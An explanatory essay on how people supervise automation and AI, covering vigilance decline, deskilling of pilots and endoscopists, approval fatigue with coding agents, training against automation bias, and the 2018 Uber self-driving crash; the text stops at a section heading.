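With AI, the combined detection rate falls by 2.5 percentage points late in the shift, compared with ten for the doctor alone, even though the doctor has become half as likely to catch what the AI misses. A hospital that tracked only the combined rate would probably conclude that AI had almost solved the problem of fatigue. But if the AI's detection rate fell to 70%, perhaps because of a new scanner, the doctor and AI together would find 77.5% late in the shift, fewer than the doctor alone.

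### The eighth hour and the twelfth

The main experiments on supervising automation are much shorter than an eight-hour shift. Parasuraman's fuel-and-gauges experiment and the FAA's radar experiment each lasted about two hours, and Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour. Clegg's joystick simulation took 30 minutes. The Berlin sessions were the longest, at three hours and 20 minutes, but the students had the aid for only two hours of that. The radiology studies cover whole shifts, but they measured how well people read images, not how often they caught an AI system's errors.

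The decline measured in a two-hour experiment is a poor guide to the twelfth hour of a shift, because most of the vigilance decrement occurs within about half an hour and rest can reverse it. An operator who takes regular breaks therefore starts afresh several times in a shift. In the eighth hour of a day shift, someone who slept well has been awake for perhaps ten hours, and the sleep experiments give little reason to expect a large decline. In the twelfth hour of a night shift, an operator who has been awake for 20 hours will probably have more lapses and notice a silent failure more slowly. How often she would accept wrong advice then is much harder to predict, because the Berlin students became more careful and Clegg's checked more without doing better.

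A hospital could measure this by planting known AI errors in ordinary work at random times throughout the shift. If staff caught 70% of the errors early in shifts and 60% late, researchers would need about 350 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one planted error per 100 cases, the study would need about 70,000 cases, which is far too many for a laboratory but a small fraction of the number that Hanna and colleagues analysed.

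## What do months of routine use do to skill and to checking?

Over months of routine use, an operator can lose skills she has stopped using and the habit of checking the automation, even if she works regular hours and feels alert. Sleep can usually relieve tiredness from a shift, but it does not restore a lost skill or habit.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals, with some examples from aviation.

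Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of his work as they can. They leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate and expect him to take over when the system fails.

Meanwhile the operator loses practice. An experienced operator can, for example, raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge thought that an experienced operator who had only monitored for a long time could become a beginner again. If he then took over and the temperature started to swing, he would struggle to tell whether the plant was faulty or he had misjudged the controls.

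The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. When he has to take over in an emergency, he also knows less about what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves him no time for that.

Operators usually have to take over from automation because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

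She also warned that the problem could take years to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant had often run it by hand and still had those skills, so a company might notice nothing wrong until they retired and people without those skills replaced them.

The argument is persuasive, but Bainbridge gave little evidence of how quickly skills fade. Research on pilots suggests that she was right that knowledge and judgment fade, but perhaps too pessimistic about skill in handling the controls.

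### Airline pilots

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

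Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out mistakes.

The pilots flew by hand fairly well, though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, turned off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 5 times in 48 when flying by hand, with or without the flight director, and once in 48 with the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rise from 2% to 10% would matter in a real cockpit, and 16 pilots are too few to rule out such a rise.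 They had more trouble with speed when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flying conditions.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All 16 had learned this method in training, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two miles or more about where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping up with the procedure. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

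The researchers also secretly switched off the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced some. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve strayed from their altitude, including all five who had not checked. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning by flying too slowly, eight of them at least four times. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included practice in recognising puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

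The study had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. The pilots might have made some of the errors anyway, because the airport was unfamiliar and their colleague was silent. But the pattern matches the 1971 results, which came from testing the same people before and after a break, so forgetting is probably a large part of the explanation.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggested that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing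 or let their minds wander.

This result would be encouraging, because it would mean that attentive monitoring is itself practice. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator may also have made mistakes because they were distracted that day, regardless of how their skills had changed over the years.

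### Endoscopists

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

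The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
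| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. The researchers point out that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why these centres fell more than the others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the whole group's results were unusually high in autumn 2021.

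A change in patients is a more serious possibility. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other way in which patients from a waiting list might differ. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

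The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI usually raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' skill had declined so much that AI could not make up the difference, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

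The doctors also had little time to lose a skill. The analysis includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor. Even counting the excluded examinations and some screening work, the total was probably small compared with the thousands they had done before. Their habits might have changed faster than their skill. For instance, they might have started waiting for the AI to mark a polyp instead of searching the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI.

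Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later, when they replied to letters about the study and described it as designed to generate hypotheses. In one of those letters, published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may be reallocating skill. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the doctors in Poland had improved at anything else.

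### Two studies that found no decline

Sánchez's review found no direct evidence on skill loss beyond the Polish study, which it rated as an early signal. At least two other studies are relevant, and both found no decline in skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Allowing for chance, their true rate after AI was probably between 23% and 31%. A decline proportional to the Polish one would have taken their rate to about 22%.

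The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. The final figure was higher than the first mostly because doctors who had always found more polyps did more of the later examinations. Adjusting for this and for differences between patients left almost no change from the first period to the last. These doctors were still learning, so ordinary progress could have hidden a small loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

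*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. In the rooms without AI, doctors' detection of adenomas did not decline over time. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived still found them at a high rate without it.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right if the doctors lost only some of their ability to find small growths. The Norwegian researchers did not count polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missing adenomas were probably less serious. This is a guess, and a change in the Polish patients would explain the difference just as well.

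Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already come to depend on it. A large American study makes it less likely that this explains the whole benefit. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared randomly chosen veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with hospitals that did not. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and AI significantly increased adenoma detection, as Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Doctors at the control hospitals had little chance to become dependent on the devices because they had not been given them.

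The evidence so far does not clearly show that experienced doctors lose skill after using AI for a few months or even a couple of years, but it does not rule out a later loss. In all these studies the doctors still moved the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, whereas the pilots had stopped navigating by beacon altogether. Skills probably fade faster when the machine takes over the whole task.

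### Do fewer approvals mean less checking?

People can also keep their skills but stop using them to check the machine. Part of this change is easy to observe with coding agents, because many ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command. A user can approve each request, or let the agent continue on its own and interrupt when something looks wrong.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Their case is plausible, but this is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts and does not measure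 the decline.

If approval fatigue is common, the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much anyone is checking. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of which are harmful. One programmer spends ten minutes a day approving every action after a three-second glance and catches 10% of the harmful ones. Another lets the agent run, spends ten minutes reading its finished work, and catches half. These figures are invented, but they show how someone who doesn't approve individual actions could be the better supervisor.

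Her method works only if the damage can be repaired later. If one of the harmful actions deletes a customer database, she will find out too late, while the programmer who approves every action has at least a small chance of stopping it. A fall in approvals is therefore more worrying for actions that are hard to reverse.

Interruptions are also hard to interpret. If experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, they may have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening. They may also be giving the agent longer or harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of mind. If interruptions fall, the agent may have improved or the user may have stopped looking. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how many serious errors the agent made and how many of them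 the user stopped in time.

Programmers have a good reason to stop approving every step an AI agent takes. Bainbridge cites a 1980 report of an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A programmer who examines each step closely may save no time by using the agent.

But people are bad at watching and intervening in the vigilance and complacency experiments. The programmer also has to understand the work well enough to see when it is going wrong, and she gets less practice at writing code herself. This kind of supervision may be sensible at first and become less safe as her knowledge fades.

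### What a qualification shows a year later

An operator usually qualifies soon after training, when she has practised recently and knows someone is assessing her. A year later she may have forgotten procedures she no longer uses, as the pilots seem to have done. She may also check less because the machine has been reliable. The machine may have changed, so that it now makes different errors from the ones she learned to look for.

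An employer can't tell from an operator's hours of experience whether she has kept up each skill. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none had kept up navigation by beacon. The employer also needs to know which tasks the operator has done herself in that time.

Repeated tests could measure this, but they would have to separate skill from checking. Suppose that an operator can catch a machine's error only if she opens the relevant data and then interprets it correctly:

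| | At qualification | A year later, with less skill | A year later, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the relevant data | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Interprets it correctly | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Catches the machine's error | 81% | 63% | 45% |

The person in the last column would miss more than half of the machine's errors, but an employer who tested only how well operators worked without the machine would find nothing wrong with her. More practice at reading the data would probably help the person in the middle column but do little for the person in the last.

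van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a loss of unaided skill, but a hospital would also need to record what happens when the AI is wrong, including whether the doctor looked at the contrary evidence and how long she took to act. Otherwise, good results with AI could simply mean that the AI was usually right.

The tests would need to start before people begin using the machine, which was not possible in Casner's study. They should include a comparison group that keeps working without it, which the Polish study lacked. The records should also cover the difficulty of the cases, the time spent on each one, the software version and how much unaided work each person had done since the last test.

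Ordinary work gives too little information to judge whether one doctor's skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 of that doctor's unaided examinations from before the change and another 800 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first three months, and at that rate each set of 800 would take almost five years to collect. A hospital could detect such a change sooner by pooling results from a large group of doctors. To assess individuals within a year, it would have to test them on a standard set of cases for which it already knew the right answers and the machine's errors.

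## Does training prevent these errors?

Training could make operators more likely to look at the right evidence or better at recognising what it means. Researchers have tried giving people more practice, warning them about automation bias, teaching them to divide their attention differently and letting them experience the machine's failures.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The claim about practice has held up better than the claim about training in general.

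### More practice

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of practice on Parasuraman's flight simulation before an automated routine took over the gauges. Participants did everything by hand during practice, so they had time to learn what a fault looked like. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) report in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* that the longer practice did not reduce complacency.

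Practice by hand might be the wrong preparation for supervising a machine, so Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 people 30 or 60 minutes of practice with the automation switched on, then tested them for an hour. Those with the shorter practice detected 49.1% of the automation's failures, and those with the longer practice detected 50.8%.

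Judging by the paper's statistics, the true effect of the extra half-hour could be anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Varying the routine's reliability made more difference. People detected 59.1% of failures when it varied and 40.9% when it was constant.

The extra practice made people respond faster and manage fuel better. But they probably didn't need to learn what a fault looked like, since people in the 1993 experiment detected nearly all the failures when they had only the gauges to watch. They needed to check the gauges more often while busy with other tasks, and practice gave them no reason to. The researchers also discouraged checking by telling them to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, while still asking them to respond to any failure of the automation.

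People also learn little from practice about mistakes they never discover, such as most of the failures they missed in this simulation. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, feedback on whether people had succeeded or failed did not change how many failures they detected. Feedback has worked better in vigilance experiments, where people have only one task to improve at. Telling people only whether they succeeded may also be less useful than showing them exactly which failure they missed.

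### Warnings, lessons and attention

Warnings are easier to provide than practice, but the evidence that they work is weak. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference to the students in Skitka's study. In an experiment with 48 airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues (2001) tested a lesson on automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify, and neither had an effect. With so few pilots divided among several conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The pilots may also have already known most of the lesson's content.

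Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that the lesson that led students to follow fewer wrong instructions did not reduce their omission errors, in which they missed events that the aid failed to announce. A possible reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind the student of the lesson. When the aid gives no alert, the student has to remember the lesson unprompted while doing something else.

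Metzger and colleagues (2000) trained the division of attention directly through *variable-priority training*, in which people practise several tasks at once and deliberately give more weight to one, then to another. People who trained this way tended to detect more automation failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since complacency seems to depend largely on where people look, this method deserves a larger test.

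### Experiencing the machine's failures

In *failure-exposure training*, operators encounter real or staged machine errors and have to catch them. Most of the evidence comes from studies at Manzey's laboratory in Berlin that use AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) showed some participants wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training and only told the others that the aid could make mistakes. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely.

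A companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether this caution carries over from one kind of failure to another. The researchers trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the procedure. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During three 20-minute training units, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the others. After each unit, the experimenter told the second group how well they had detected the faults.

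All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It correctly handled 11 of the 14 faults in that time, but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
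| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Each group had only about ten people, but a fall from 80% to 18% is hard to attribute to chance. The warning also achieved little, since everyone in the 80% had heard it less than two hours before.

The difference disappeared at the second missed fault. By then the students without exposure had experienced a failure during the test, and they did about as well as the others. Training therefore taught people in advance what they would otherwise have learned from their first real failure, which is still valuable if that failure could kill someone.

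The exposure did not improve how the students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, and most students in both accepted the wrong diagnosis. The Berlin researchers had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more while the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training must include failures of every function the automation performs.

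Staging errors in each function during training is feasible for a machine with two functions, such as raising alarms and diagnosing faults. It is much harder for a language model, which can invent a reference, overlook a symptom or write code that fails to account for refunds. Nobody can stage every kind of error, and it is unclear how broadly people would generalise from the ones they meet. After seeing an invented reference, they might become careful about all of the model's factual claims, or only about its references.

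### How long the effect lasts

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that exposure to an aid's errors can also make people less likely to accept its wrong advice. The study trained 88 engineering students on AutoCAMS over two sessions, then tested them in a third. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the test was wrong. All the students then saw a series of correct diagnoses and a final wrong one. Of those who had seen the earlier error, 4.5% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

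Students who saw the aid make an early error opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check each later diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it kept giving correct answers, but they kept checking at the higher rate. The error came during the working session, not in training, but a trainer could stage the same event.

The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final error:

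| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Accepted it, no earlier error | Accepted it, one earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit came from the students tested after half an hour. After two hours, the two groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to establish that the effect faded, and the steady checking suggests it did not. But the overall figures of 4.5% and 20.4% do not show that exposure still helps after two hours, let alone after six months.

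More checking also does not always prevent the error. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every necessary reading. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those readings had been, four of the five could not report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. It might therefore help to ask trainees to say what each reading shows before they approve a repair, but the experiment did not test this.

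### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Courses on AI for professionals usually teach how the systems work and where they go wrong. In the summer of 2025, a Lahore research group tested how physicians who had taken such a course responded to wrong AI advice. The group published the trial in a journal in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

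The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) available for each. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. The physicians could ignore the recommendations and use ordinary medical sources, but about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

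Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

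These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received sound advice in three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with about 90% in the first group. So the physicians often reached the right answer despite the bad advice, although some probably did so because they never read it.

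Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but not whether training reduced their errors. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the aim was to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT, which does not require an untrained group. The Lahore group has since tried on-screen cues about the accuracy of the advice (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026).

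In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also objected that wrong information has this effect on physicians whatever its source. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's mistaken opinion might have lowered the scores just as much. To show that the physicians deferred to the machine in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same wrong advice under a colleague's name.

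The objection is a good reason to question the term "automation bias". It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to offer ChatGPT, because wrong advice harms the patient whatever its source, and the model can give far more advice than any colleague. But it affects what a course should contain. If physicians are equally open to wrong advice from anyone, lessons on how language models work may not address the problem, and practice at testing any proposed diagnosis against the evidence would be more useful.

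### What AI training might improve

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the same group, with 60 physicians who had also taken AI training. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to a language model as well as ordinary sources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored an average of 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, and the two groups took about the same time.

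This is a large benefit from the model, but again everyone was trained. People who credit the course usually compare this result with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the American trial in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped. The researchers in that trial had not trained the participants to use the model.

The comparison is less favourable to training than it looks. With a model, the trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71% and the Americans 76%. The gain was larger in Pakistan because physicians without a model scored much lower there (43% against 74%). Differences in the cases, the marking and the physicians' backgrounds may all have contributed to that gap.

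A more informative comparison is between physicians and the model working alone. In Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that in the American trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, which puts it about 14 points above those who had it. If the course had taught physicians to get the most from a model, the gap in Pakistan should have been much smaller than the American one. It was only slightly smaller, and differences between the trials could easily explain that.

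The two Lahore trials together suggest that partly wrong advice was better than none. Physicians in the later trial scored 73.3% even with errors in half of the recommendations, compared with 42.6% for physicians who worked without a model in the earlier trial. The later cases or marking may have been easier, since physicians with an unaltered model also scored higher in that trial (84.9% against 71.4%). But subtracting that 13.5-point difference would still leave the misled group at about 60%. A trial with a third group, working without ChatGPT, could settle the question.

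### Comparing trained and untrained users

A teaching exercise with 185 medical students has the same limitation as the Lahore trials. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose first rankings were weakest gained most.

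Students whose answers got better and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell good influence from bad. But a student who changes her ranking after reading the chatbot's reply would probably call the reply influential even if she doubted the change. Because all the students heard the lecture, we also can't tell whether it prevented many bad changes or none.

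There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject protects people, though it comes from comparing people who already differed in expertise. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than inexperienced ones. Sánchez reports that moderately experienced readers graded only 24.8% of the cases with wrong suggestions correctly, little better than inexperienced readers, so the protection seems to come late in a career. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the coding agent's silent defects than beginners, while experience with such agents made no measurable difference.

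A study of 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much larger difference. The odds of automation bias among residents at the higher level of training were 0.09 times those among residents at the lower level. For example, if half of the junior residents' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of the senior residents' decisions would. The residents judged written scenarios, not images, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm such a strong effect.

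Subject knowledge probably helps people recognise a wrong answer more than it prompts them to check for one when they are busy. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers knew how to interpret their displays but still missed failures when they stopped looking at them.

A direct test of AI training would randomly assign people to take a course or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. The right advice is needed because a course could make people more suspicious of all advice. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and an untrained doctor catches 15 of those errors. After a course she catches 30, but she also replaces 2% of the system's 950 correct answers with wrong ones. Her total rises from 35 errors to 39, because she misses 20 of the system's errors and adds 19 of her own. A test that used only wrong advice would show that she caught twice as many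 errors, but not that she had added new ones.

Failure-exposure training carries the same risk. The Berlin trainees saw the machine miss two faults in ten, and a trainee who took that rate as normal would check a reliable machine far too often. She would probably adjust once she saw how rarely it failed, as observers in vigilance experiments do, but she might also lose the caution that the training gave her.

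### Was the 2010 review right?

Parasuraman and Manzey's statement is defensible if "prevented" means eliminated, because no training in these experiments eliminated the errors. But most readers will probably take it to mean that training does not help, and there was already evidence against that in 2010. Skitka's lesson had reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. In the 2008 experiments, which Manzey worked on, exposure to failures had increased checking and sharply reduced missed faults. In his 2012 experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong diagnoses after such exposure, and Manzey and colleagues suggested that designers of operator training take this into account.

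The pessimistic reading fits professionals somewhat better. The clear successes all involved students, and the results on exposing trainees to automation failures come from one laboratory and one simulation. The 48 airline pilots showed no measurable benefit from their lesson. Casner's Boeing 747 pilots whose airline training had sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled faulty instruments no better than the others, although that comparison was not randomised and their training may have involved different faults.

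None of these experiments exposed professionals to a specific kind of automation failure and then tested them on the same kind months later. The longest gap between exposure and test was about two hours. An airline or hospital that offers such training once a year therefore has no evidence that the effect lasts until the next session. It could find out by retesting small groups after one, three and six months, using errors the trainees do not expect.

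## What happened when trained operators supervised self-driving cars?

The best-documented case of a trained operator missing a failure months after training is a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

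### Training and instructions

Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks. Trainees spent a week learning company policy and getting used to the car, then a week mostly on a closed course and on the road. There they practised scanning for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, with motorised dummies in their path. They also studied the system's limitations and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the final week a mentor rode with them on public roads.

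Vasquez completed the course and later refresher classes. She then supervised the car on the same 11.2-mile route 73 times. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it gave her an award for her performance in late 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so the award is weak evidence of how well she watched the road.

The company banned phone use and told operators to monitor both the road and the system, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash, and the operator's training had covered jaywalkers. It is less clear whether trainees ever practised responding when the system was driving and failed to react to a pedestrian. The Berlin experiments suggest that they needed this kind of practice.

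### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started in June 2017, two people rode in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber said the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

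The NTSB thought the second operator had helped keep watch and reminded the driver of her duties. This may be optimistic, since Skitka's pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone. But a passenger would probably have noticed a driver who kept looking at a phone.

Uber depended on colleagues to report such behaviour. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and operators who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

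### Where she looked

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time it was moving. Her longest glance came on the previous lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. It lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph.

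In the three minutes before the impact, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last one began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

A television show streamed from her video service account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no input. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone on her knee. Streaming records don't show which screen she was looking at, but in either case she was not watching the road.

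Vasquez could respond quickly to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. The system gave no alert about Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before the impact, so Vasquez's failure to act was an omission error, like that of the Royal Majesty's officers.

Long hours probably don't explain Vasquez's inattention. She had been driving or supervising for about 45 minutes, and the 26.5-second glance came about 15 minutes after the car entered the public road. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, although she had travelled to Tucson and back that day, more than 200 miles in all.

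### What the software detected

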